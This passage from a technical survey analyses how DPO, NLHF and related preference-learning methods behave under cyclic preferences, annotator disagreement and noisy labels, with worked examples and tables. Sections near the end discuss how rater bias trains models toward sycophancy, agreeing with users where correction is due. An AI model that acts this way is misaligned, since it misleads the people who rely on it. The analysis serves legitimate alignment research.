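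Gupta and Kumar call their cycles "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another, pointing out that the cycles are concentrated in a few documents. If cyclic triples were scattered independently, Mistral's 4.1% rate would produce at least one cycle in about 90% of documents, but only 50% had any. In the document with the highest rate, nearly a third of the triples were cyclic. This clustering is weak evidence against noise because triples share comparisons. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, that one mistake creates six cycles.

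A more systematic cause is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found that it only partly explains the contradictions. Judging each pair in both orders helps. Rewording the instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025), a study of the training data of AI judges, notes that an earlier attempt with six prompt templates brought only limited improvement.

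### Whether cycles are common enough to matter

Cycles are worth taking seriously because they affect many prompts. In Gupta and Kumar's study, between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

The counterargument is that most of these cycles disappear on average. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models. A network trained with DPO also combines evidence from thousands of prompts, so contradictions in random directions should largely cancel out. But the averaged win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores, and the ranking of models still depended on which model the others were compared against. Comparing whole models could also miss a cycle among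 kinds of answer, such as thorough, brief and friendly ones, because every model writes a mixture of them.

Whether cycles appear also depends on the labelling method. A judge that scores each answer separately, like the one behind the larger Apertus model's static dataset, can't produce a cycle for any prompt. But scoring can hide conflicts in the judge's preferences. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's scores disagreed with its own direct comparisons for 23% of pairs, including pairs with equal scores where the comparison had a winner.

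Strong cycles are probably uncommon in DPO data, and the risk is greatest when a weak judge directly compares similar answers. All the judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be more consistent. The number of cyclic triples is a poor guide to the harm they cause. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* points out that the count doesn't always rise as preferences move further from a consistent order. The triangle-curl in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* accounts for the strength of each violation, but it requires win rates, not single labels.

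### When people disagree without a cycle

The previous section showed that DPO can pass over an answer that wins every head-to-head vote. This can happen even when each annotator has a consistent ranking. Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, and B beats C every time. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, A's average win rate is 60%, B's is 70% and C's is 20%.

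DPO ranks B first, as the Borda count does. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each answer's total wins, and a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their average win rates. Here B scores 0.305 above A. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces B 95% of the time and A 5%, although three out of five annotators like A best.

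If the developer had left C out, a policy trained on the same annotators' preferences would have written A 98% of the time. No annotator ranks C first, but including it puts B ahead of A, because annotators always prefer B to C but prefer A to C only 60% of the time. Whether B should win is a question about voting rules, which the next section discusses.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to annotators of different types, each type with its own reward function. With unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward ranks answers by their average win rate against the opponents in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues think a policy should instead maximise the average reward across annotators, which doesn't depend on how the developer sampled the comparisons.

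Their example concerns the length of summaries. The three types of annotator are equally common:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first because two of the three types prefer them to long summaries and two prefer them to short ones. They get only 50.3% of the votes against either alternative. Still, at β = 0.1 the DPO policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the policy that is optimal for the average reward.

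Shirali and colleagues found a similar effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the share of each group that chose each answer. The third of the four answers had the highest average win rate, while the last, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed which one had the highest average win rate. The survey wasn't about language models, but it shows that the effect doesn't require invented preferences.

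More anonymous comparisons can't fix this, because they don't contain enough information to recover the average reward. Shirali and colleagues propose an approximate correction to DPO that uses pairs of comparisons from the same annotator. An exact method exists if every type of annotator labels every pair, but it learns only from the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can use the pairs on which types disagree and still converge to the right policy.

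### How much welfare the votes can lose

The summaries example shows that votes record which answer people prefer but carry little information about how strongly they prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse off this can leave users. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and assume that the user prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(k(u_A-u_B))$. The constant $k$ measures how sharply users distinguish answers and is separate from DPO's β. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it trains.

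In an example with $k = 10$ and two answers, 60% of users get a utility of 0.3 from A and 0 from B, and the other 40% get 0 from A and 1 from B. A wins 57% of the comparisons, so with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO trains the policy to output A 95% of the time. The average utility is 0.19, less than half of the 0.40 that users would get if the policy always output B.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly $k/2$ if each user contributes a single comparison. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains towards a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this limit even when the policy must stay close to a reference policy. Without that constraint, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $k$ and at most proportional to $k^2$. With the constraint, their distortion can grow exponentially in $k$, and it has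 no upper limit if the developer doesn't sample the two answers in each pair independently.

These are worst cases, so they don't imply that NLHF serves users better on ordinary data. They also assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that can set each probability separately. Under those assumptions, the gap between DPO and NLHF comes from how each method combines the votes, and it can occur even when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

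## Preference models that allow cycles, and what they cost

DPO fails on preference cycles because its preference model can't represent them, and even if it could, the training target would still require one score per answer. Researchers have proposed replacements for both the model and the target. These work in theory, but most of their reported gains over DPO seem to have other causes.

### Vectors instead of scores

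*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduces the General Preference Model (GPM), which gives each answer a vector where Bradley-Terry gives it a number. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are

$$s(y \succ y') = \lambda\,(v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1)$$

where $v$ and $v'$ are the two answers' vectors and $\lambda$ is a scale that the model sets for each prompt. Swapping the answers flips the sign, so the two win probabilities always add up to one.

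For vectors of length one, the bracket is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from $v$ to $v'$. An answer therefore beats any answer less than half a turn ahead of it, which allows cycles like rock-paper-scissors. If A is at $(1, 0)$, B at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C at $(-0.5, -0.87)$, they are a third of a turn apart, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a bracket of 0.87. With $\lambda = 2.54$ the log-odds are 2.2, which gives the 90% cycle that no set of scores can fit.

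Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form $(r, 1)$ and $\lambda = 1$, so the formula reduces to $r - r'$. The trained GPM keeps its vectors at length one, so it can't use this form exactly, but answers whose vectors lie within a narrow arc behave almost as if they had scores.

Two coordinates can't represent every pattern of preferences, so the full model sums the contributions of several such planes, each with its own $\lambda$. With $n$ answers, $2n$ coordinates are enough to represent any table of log-odds. The network processes each answer once, so comparing 16 answers takes 16 passes. A model that processes two answers together can also represent cycles, but it needs 120 passes, and its output can depend on which answer comes first.

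On the four datasets of constructed cycles described earlier, GPM predicted every preference correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted 50% to 63% correctly. No ranking could have scored above 67% on these cycles. The test comparisons differed from the training comparisons but came from the same dataset, so the result shows that GPM can store cycles, but not that it would correctly predict preferences in new ones.

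GPM also outperformed Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter base model. GPM's scores are for the best of four vector sizes for each base model. RewardBench doesn't test for cycles, so the extra coordinates may simply have made the model easier to fit.

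### Separating the ranking from the cycle

A GPM with one plane can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle, because the members are spread all the way around the circle and can't all be within half a turn ahead of that answer. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that a second plane makes this possible for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of planes there is a cycle for which the model can't represent such a winner. This limit matters because the winner might be the one safe or correct answer, while the answers in the cycle differ only in style.

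Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$s(y \succ y') = r(y) - r(y') + v^{\top} W v'$$

Here $W$ is an antisymmetric matrix, so the last term is a sum of planes like those in GPM. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the cyclic term between two answers cannot exceed 2.54. A fourth answer whose score is more than 2.54 above the others therefore beats all three, whatever the direction of its vector.

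Any antisymmetric table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into score gaps and a remainder that averages to zero for each answer over all its opponents. DPO discards this remainder. Each answer's score is its average log-odds against a random opponent, the same ideal score that appeared in the bound on DPO's excess loss.

The division between the score part and the cyclic part holds only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues assume this, but fixing the vectors' length doesn't guarantee it, so in a trained model part of the ranking can end up in the cyclic term. They report a gain of 1.23% on RewardBench 2 with a 2-billion-parameter model. Their training method starts with the score part and gradually adds the cyclic part, so that the policy first learns which answers are better overall.

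### A game between two policies

A model that stores cycles still doesn't say what the policy should do about them. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, answer this with a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. Their method, NLHF, looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

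The policy $\pi^*$ has the highest worst-case win rate against any opponent. Because the game is symmetric, $\pi^*$ wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

In the 90% cycle, the equilibrium policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each. A policy that favoured A would lose to one that favoured C. Likewise, favouring B would lose to favouring A, and favouring C would lose to favouring B.

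Like DPO, NLHF usually includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy, with a strength $\tau$ that does the job of β. Holliday and colleagues express the equilibrium in a form that is equivalent to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{P(y \succ \pi)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $P(y \succ \pi)$ is the answer's average win rate against the policy itself. IPO's optimum has the same shape, except that there the opponents come from a sampling distribution the developer picks. In NLHF the policy appears on both sides of the equation, so nobody can simply read off the solution. Training has to search for it.

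Suppose the reference policy writes A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. For the 90% cycle, with all pairs compared equally often, solving the equation gives:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, any β | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| NLHF, τ = 1 | 89% | 4% | 7% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 46% | 10% | 44% |
| NLHF, τ = 0.01 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| NLHF without the penalty | 33% | 33% | 33% |

As before, DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged, but a policy that always wrote C would beat it in 84% of comparisons.

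NLHF also removes most of the dependence on the sampling plan. Comparing a pair more often helps a preference model learn that pair's win rate more accurately, but doesn't change the win rate itself. When A was compared with B twice as often, the DPO model produced A 96% of the time from a uniform reference. With accurate win rates, an NLHF model would still produce each answer a third of the time.

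The same is true without a cycle. In the earlier example, where A beat both rivals 58% of the time and B beat C 92% of the time, the DPO policy wrote B 93% of the time. Without the penalty, the NLHF equilibrium policy always writes A. With the penalty and a uniform reference, it writes A 59% of the time at τ = 0.1 and nearly always at τ = 0.01.

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) finds that the game still favours the head-to-head winner under many distortions of the win rates. If the payoff for a win rate of $t$ is $\Psi(t)$, the winner gets all the probability exactly when every win rate above one half has a payoff at least as large as a tie's and every win rate below one half has a smaller one. An overconfident judge would therefore lead to the same winner, provided it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in each pair.

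Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also serves a divided population better. In their example, three types of people have preferences that together form a weak cycle. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the probability and shifts smoothly as the mix of types changes, whereas a policy that maximises a Bradley-Terry reward puts all its probability on one answer and can jump to another after a tiny change in the mix. But their comparison leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference, which can prevent such jumps. If one type's share of the population is a percentage point below a third and the other two make up the difference, DPO with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference would give the answers probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%.

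### Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, search for the equilibrium by having a policy compete against itself. Each round of their method, SPPO, goes as follows:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes five answers to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares the answers with each other. In the experiments this was PairRM, a small model that reads both answers together and can represent cycles.
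3. Each answer's win rates against the sample are averaged to give $\hat P(y \succ \pi_t)$.
4. The best and worst answers go into the training set.
5. Training moves the policy towards the target $\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12\big)$ by minimising the squared error, and the result becomes the next round's $\pi_t$.

SPPO gives each answer its own target, so an answer becomes more likely if it wins more than half of its comparisons and less likely if it wins less than half. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two answers, so it can fall even while both become less likely.

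The convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, with a step size that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The latest policy can move away from the equilibrium. Take the 90% cycle again, with β = 0.1 and exact updates, and start from a policy that slightly overuses A:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 39% | 7% | 53% |
| 2 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
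| 3 | 0.03% | 72% | 28% |

Each round trains the policy to beat its previous version. Developers normally release the last model, not an average of all the earlier ones, so the guarantee has little bearing on the model people use. Wu and colleagues also ran only three rounds, at the equivalent of β = 0.001. At that setting, an answer with a 60% win rate has a target of $e^{100}$ times its old probability, and an error of one percentage point in the win rate changes the target by a factor of $e^{10}$. The learning rate and the length of the run must have determined how far the policy moved. *S-SPPO* (2026) criticises SPPO's targets as uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

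Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' algorithm, avoids the need to average policies. The current policy competes against a blend of itself and the initial policy, which reduces cycling. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, if the policy can set every probability separately.

### Whether the gains come from handling cycles

Several of these methods beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, which are comparable only within a row because the studies used different judges and opponents.

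| Study | Base model | DPO | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 22.3% | SPPO: 28.5% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 37.0% | Direct Nash Optimization: 45.3% |
| Tsai and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 7.1% | Direct Nash Optimization: 18.4% |
| Umer and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | General Preference Reinforcement Learning: 56.5% |

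SPPO had the fairest comparison. Its DPO baseline also generated new answers in every round and used the same preference model, so fresh data can't explain the gap. Tuning may explain part of it, because another group's public model reached 26.4% after three rounds of DPO from the same starting point and with the same preference model.

Cycles probably explain very little of SPPO's performance. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment but estimated each win rate from just the two selected answers, which can't form a cycle, SPPO still reached 28.3%. The more likely cause is the one they emphasise, that SPPO sets a separate target for each answer.

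The evidence from Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) is even weaker. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented its practical version, in which the current model writes five answers, GPT-4o adds a sixth, and GPT-4o then scores all six from 0 to 6. The model is trained with an ordinary DPO loss on pairs whose scores differ enough, and the reference policy is replaced every round. Because each answer gets a single score, the preferences for a given prompt can't form a cycle. Chen, He and colleagues also proved that DPO's even split on a cycle is unstable when the reference is replaced every round, as it is here. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences.

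Their ablations point to other causes. Without GPT-4o's answers, the Llama model reached 37.0%, the same as DPO on a fixed dataset, even though it still trained on its own fresh answers. Leaving out the pairs carried over from earlier rounds lowered the score by 9.9 points in a matched comparison. These comparisons are rough because each figure comes from a single run, and the budgets for DNO and the DPO baseline differed. GPT-4o was also the judge and the opponent in the evaluation, which may have favoured a model trained on its answers. A full run took about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 processors.

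The most direct test swaps only the preference model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with either a Bradley-Terry reward model or GPM, using SPPO and a variant called GPO that replaces win rates with log-odds. After three rounds the win rates were:

| Training method and size of preference model | Length-adjusted: Bradley-Terry | Length-adjusted: GPM | Unadjusted: Bradley-Terry | Unadjusted: GPM |
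|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 40.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% | 45.6% |
| SPPO, 8B | 42.6% | 39.5% | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| GPO, 2B | 42.2% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| GPO, 8B | 40.4% | 39.0% | 38.6% | 41.5% |

GPM won all four comparisons before the benchmark corrected for length and lost all four after. Its models wrote longer answers, and the judge's preference for longer answers may explain much of GPM's apparent advantage. Any benefit from representing cycles was too small to show in these comparisons.

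Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, got much better results with GPM. Their method samples new answers at every training step and compares them separately in each of GPM's planes. It then rescales the results so that no plane dominates and reduces the weight of any plane that the policy starts to exploit. It reached 56.5%, with shorter answers than any other method in their comparison, while standard reinforcement learning with a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size reached 41.9%. Sampling new answers alone therefore added little to DPO's 40.3%. But the rescaling and reweighting would help against a policy that exploits one quality, such as length, even if no preferences were cyclic, and Umer and colleagues did not separate that benefit from the effect of handling cycles.

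### What the equilibrium costs

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. The NLHF equilibrium without a penalty then gives each answer a probability of one third. If annotators come to like A more, so that it beats B 70% of the time, A's share falls to 25%, B's also falls to 25% and C's rises to 50%.

This happens because B now loses more often, so B appears less often at equilibrium. Since B beats C, C then becomes more common, and C beats A. With equal sampling, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, DPO would raise A from 33% to 75%.

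Here NLHF violates what voting theorists call monotonicity. Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF satisfies this property for every possible set of votes only if τ is at least 3/8, or at least 1/8 if every annotator ranks all the answers. At these values, NLHF favours the majority's choice only weakly. With two answers, it multiplies the odds of that choice by $e^{(p-0.5)/\tau}$, where $p$ is that choice's share of the vote. At τ = 1/8, a 60% majority multiplies the odds by only 2.2, compared with 58 for DPO at β = 0.1. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their main experiments, well below both thresholds.

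NLHF's result also depends on the order of the training data. DPO multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that comes from the labels alone, so training to the optimum on one dataset and then on another gives the same policy in either order. In NLHF, the factor also depends on the policy. Holliday and colleagues split the votes on one real prompt into two groups and computed the equilibrium for Mistral-Nemo at τ = 0.01. Reversing the order of the groups moved nearly all the probability from one answer to another. Developers who train in stages would have to tune the order too.

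Under DPO, adding a voter who ranks an answer first can make that answer less likely, a flaw NLHF shares. In one case with Mistral-Nemo at β = 0.1, such a voter lowered the answer's probability from 87% to 27%. In another, with Qwen2.5, adding a voter who ranked an answer last raised that answer's probability from 7% to 99.9%.

This can happen because the new voter ranks the other answers too. Suppose the Bradley-Terry fit has A beating B 95% of the time and C 80% of the time, which implies that C beats B 83% of the time. A new ballot ranks them A, B, C. The fit already predicted A's wins, so they barely change A's score, but it gave B only a 17% chance of beating C. Relative to C's score, B's rises about twice as much as A's. If the reference policy strongly favours B, a low β turns this into a large shift of probability from A to B.

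DPO still satisfies monotonicity, because that property concerns only voters who are already in the data.

Holliday and colleagues went back to OpenAI's CoVal dataset to see how often these problems arise. The dataset has 1,399 sets of rankings, each from about 17 people. They call a set sensitive if changing or removing one voter's ranking can move an answer's probability by at least one percentage point. Between 13 and 332 sets were sensitive, depending on the model and settings.

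| Problem | Method | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A voter ranks an answer higher and it becomes less likely | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | about 5% of sensitive sets |
| | NLHF, τ = 0.1 | 0% of sensitive sets |
| | DPO | never |
| An added voter ranks an answer first or last and it moves the wrong way | NLHF | up to about 18% of sensitive sets |
| | DPO, β = 0.1 | 14–20% of sensitive sets |
| | DPO, β = 0.5 | up to about 22% of sensitive sets |
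| The order of the data changes the result | NLHF, τ = 0.01 | at least 18–21% of all sets |
| | DPO | never |

Order dependence looks like the most serious of the three problems in practice. It affected about a fifth of all sets, and in those sets the two final policies' probabilities differed by a median of at least 35 percentage points. The problems caused by a single voter typically shifted probabilities by 5 to 10 points, although DPO's worst cases were much larger. These problems were also rarer than the table may suggest, since even 22% of 332 sets is only about 5% of the dataset.

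Models trained with Nash-MD showed roughly the same pattern, with frequent and sometimes very large order effects. They also failed in a way that the formula doesn't predict. In some cases the voters strongly supported an answer that the reference policy almost never wrote. The equilibrium gave that answer nearly all the probability, but training moved the model to a different answer that had been more likely at the start. Nash-MD learns from answers that the model samples, so it will struggle to find one that the model almost never samples. Holliday and colleagues could not fix this failure by changing the training settings.

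### Why this doesn't cure sycophancy

NLHF does not correct for bias in raters' preferences. If raters consistently prefer an answer that agrees with the user, that answer wins every comparison, and without a penalty the model at equilibrium produces only that answer. Liu and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium with a single answer exactly when one answer beats all the others, even if the others form a cycle. The agreeing answer would therefore still win if raters' preferences among the answers that correct the user were cyclic.

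The penalty doesn't reliably help either. In the earlier example, where raters favoured agreement 60% of the time, DPO at β = 0.1 raised the rate of agreement from 20% to 94%. NLHF's equilibrium agrees 40% of the time at τ = 0.1, but more than 99.9% of the time at τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used. A preference model that allows cycles makes no difference here, because two answers can't form a cycle and Bradley-Terry already fits the raters' bias exactly.

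## When DPO amplifies wrong labels and when it does not

Annotators get tired, misread answers and click the wrong button, and DPO trains on the resulting labels as if they were correct. The damage depends more on whether the errors favour one kind of answer than on how many labels are wrong.

### Random flips shrink a preference but keep its direction

Suppose each label has the same probability $\eta$ of ending up reversed, whichever answer is better. If people truly prefer A to B with probability $p$, the recorded rate is

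$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\eta)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

Randomly flipping a fraction $\eta$ of the labels multiplies a preference's distance from 50% by $1-2\eta$. If fewer than half of the labels flip, the majority still prefers the same response. With 20% of labels flipped, a true 90% preference appears as 74% in the data, and its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 1.05.

With unlimited labels, DPO matches the recorded rate, so random noise leaves the policy closer to its reference. The table shows the effect on a true 60% majority at β = 0.1, when the reference policy writes both answers equally often:

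| Labels flipped | Recorded majority for A | Odds of A multiply by | Policy writes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 58 | 98% |
| 10% | 58% | 25 | 96% |
| 20% | 56% | 11 | 92% |
| 30% | 54% | 5 | 83% |
| 40% | 52% | 2.2 | 69% |

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the same formula in *ROPO* and conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, because the fitted probability moves by $2\eta\,|p-\frac12|$. That is true, but the probability always moves towards $\frac12$.

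Random flips also produce labels that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even when the true preferences do. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, each of those rates falls to 74%, and the recorded rate for A over C is 79%, where Bradley-Terry would predict 89%. But the noise shrinks every preference's distance from 50% by the same factor, so the recorded preferences are still strongly transitive. DPO therefore ranks the answers correctly if developers draw both answers in each pair independently from the same source. If they compare some pairs much more often than others, DPO can get the order wrong.

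Label noise multiplies the signal by $1-2\eta$, so finding the majority with the same confidence takes roughly $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times at 40%. Im and Li (2025) find the same factor in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, a theoretical analysis of the early steps of training, before the loss has fallen far.

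### When each pair has only one label

If people prefer the better answer 90% of the time and 20% of labels are flipped, 26% of single labels favour the worse answer. With thousands of labels per pair, DPO would still learn to prefer the better answer in every pair. But most datasets have few labels per pair, and a network that memorised one label per pair would get 26% of the pairs wrong.

Azar and colleagues' argument about unanimous labels applies equally to a wrong label that no other label contradicts. DPO would treat that label as certain, and the optimal policy would never produce the better answer, whatever the value of β.

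Real training runs stop before this happens. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns first and overfit wrong labels later. A single pass over the data, as in the Olmo 3 and Apertus runs, should therefore leave less time to memorise wrong labels than several passes would.

### How hard a wrong label pulls

DPO's gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their labels, so when the policy is right and a label is wrong, the wrong label gets more weight than a correct one would. At a margin of 2 for the better answer, a correct label has a weight of $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ and a flipped one has a weight of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, about 7.4 times as much. If everyone prefers the better answer and 10% of labels are flipped, the flipped labels supply 45% of the total weight.

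Liang and colleagues warn that this weighting may amplify noise. When a pair has many labels, though, the weighting makes training settle at the log-odds of the vote. It does harm when a pair's only label is wrong, because only what the network has learned from similar pairs then counteracts that label.

The imbalance also takes time to develop. All margins start at zero, where correct and flipped labels have equal weight in the gradient. At β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the log-odds between the two answers to change by 20, and at β = 0.01 by 200. Early in training, random flips mainly weaken the average push towards better answers, because opposing gradients partly cancel. The push falls to $1-2\eta$ of its full strength, or 40% when 30% of labels are flipped.

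### What a low β does to errors

The optimal policy divides each score by β, including any error in the score. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) makes this step explicit for policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of known features. Fitting the labels estimates β times the required change in the weights, so recovering the policy means dividing both the estimate and its error by β.

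Random flips can still reverse a preference by chance. Suppose 100 annotators each label a pair on which the true majority is 60%. The vote goes the wrong way about 2% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the expected majority falls to 56%, and the vote goes the wrong way about 11% of the time. A 55 to 45 vote for the worse answer puts its score only 0.2 ahead, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of giving it rather than the better answer by 7.4.

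A low β makes each mistake larger, but it magnifies correct preferences in the same way, so it doesn't change how often the policy moves in the wrong direction. RLHF with the same β also divides its scores by β, so this mechanism isn't specific to DPO.

### Errors that depend on the pair

Annotators presumably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example because long answers take more effort to compare. Xu, Ye and colleagues model this by giving each pair its own probability that the label is flipped. That probability depends on the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model and how far apart the implicit rewards are. These features stay the same if the two answers swap places, so the noise model can represent pairs that are hard to judge but not annotators who favour the longer answer.

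If every flip probability stays below one half, the majority label for each pair is still correct, but the ranking can be wrong. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 93%, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. Annotators label the first two pairs accurately but flip 40% of the labels when comparing A with C, perhaps because both answers are long. The recorded rate for A over C drops to 59%. Most labels still favour A over B and A over C, but with equal sampling A's average win rate is 59%, compared with 65% for B. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, DPO makes B about five times as likely as A. With accurate labels, it would make A 58 times as likely as B.

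In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) simulated a similar problem in which scores were weighted sums of features. They measured the angle between the true weights and those learned with DPO's logistic loss. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the angle was about 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and about 34 degrees when the chance of a flip depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With correct labels, it was about 9 degrees in both settings.

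### Errors that favour one side

Errors that all point the same way can reverse a preference even with unlimited labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer an answer that corrects the user, but a fifth of those labels flip towards the answer that agrees. Only 48% of the labels still favour the correction. These errors make up 12% of all labels. The table compares them with the same number of random errors, at β = 0.1, for a reference policy that agrees 20% of the time:

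| Labels | Recorded vote for the correction | Optimal policy agrees |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 60% | 0.4% |
| 12% wrong, in random directions | 57.6% | 1.2% |
| 12% wrong, all towards agreement | 48% | 36% |

One-directional errors reverse a narrow majority more easily than a large one. Reversing a 60% majority takes flipping just over a sixth of its labels, compared with just over a third for a 75% majority and about 44% for a 90% majority. Random flips can't reverse any of these majorities until more than half of all labels are wrong.

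Sycophantic labelling belongs in this category if annotators were asked to choose the more accurate answer. The 58% vote for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF could therefore reflect either a true preference for being agreed with or a preference for accuracy that directed errors have reversed, and DPO trains the same policy in both cases.

Zhou and colleagues study the extreme case, in which an adversary inspects the dataset and changes a chosen fraction α of its labels. If labels are instead flipped at random at a known rate, and the loss corrects for this, their upper bound on the policy's shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. With the adversary, the bound keeps a term proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ however much data there is. The actual harm could be smaller than the bound, but the 48% vote shows that this kind of error needn't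 disappear with more data.

### Experiments that add wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test with T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model. The model summarised Reddit posts and replied to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. An 11-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true preferences, and was used to label the pairs and to compare the trained policy with the supervised model it started from. The researchers corrupted the labels by flipping them at random, drawing them from a flatter sigmoid or adding random errors to the reward model's scores.

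Adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. As in the table for random flips at the start of this section, most of the loss came at high noise rates. The trained policy still beat its starting point when 45% of the labels were wrong. Liang et al. and Xu, Ye et al. both cite the 30-point loss without mentioning that it occurs only at very high noise rates.

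The three kinds of noise did similar harm when they occurred at the same rate, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the harm depends on the rate of noise rather than its type. But none of the three systematically favoured one kind of answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to agreement bias. Raising β didn't help and sometimes made the results worse.

Im and Li found that the data matter as much as the noise rate. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that either did or didn't express a given trait, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped, and tested whether the margin had the right sign on new statements. As the flip rate rose, accuracy fell later for a trait whose two groups of statements were far apart in the model's internal representation (a distance of 18.3) than for one whose groups were close together (5.1). The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups better for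 both traits and was more robust, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and was less robust. This supports the idea that similar pairs can outweigh a wrong label, provided that the network represents them as similar. The test measured only classification, not the quality of the model's writing.

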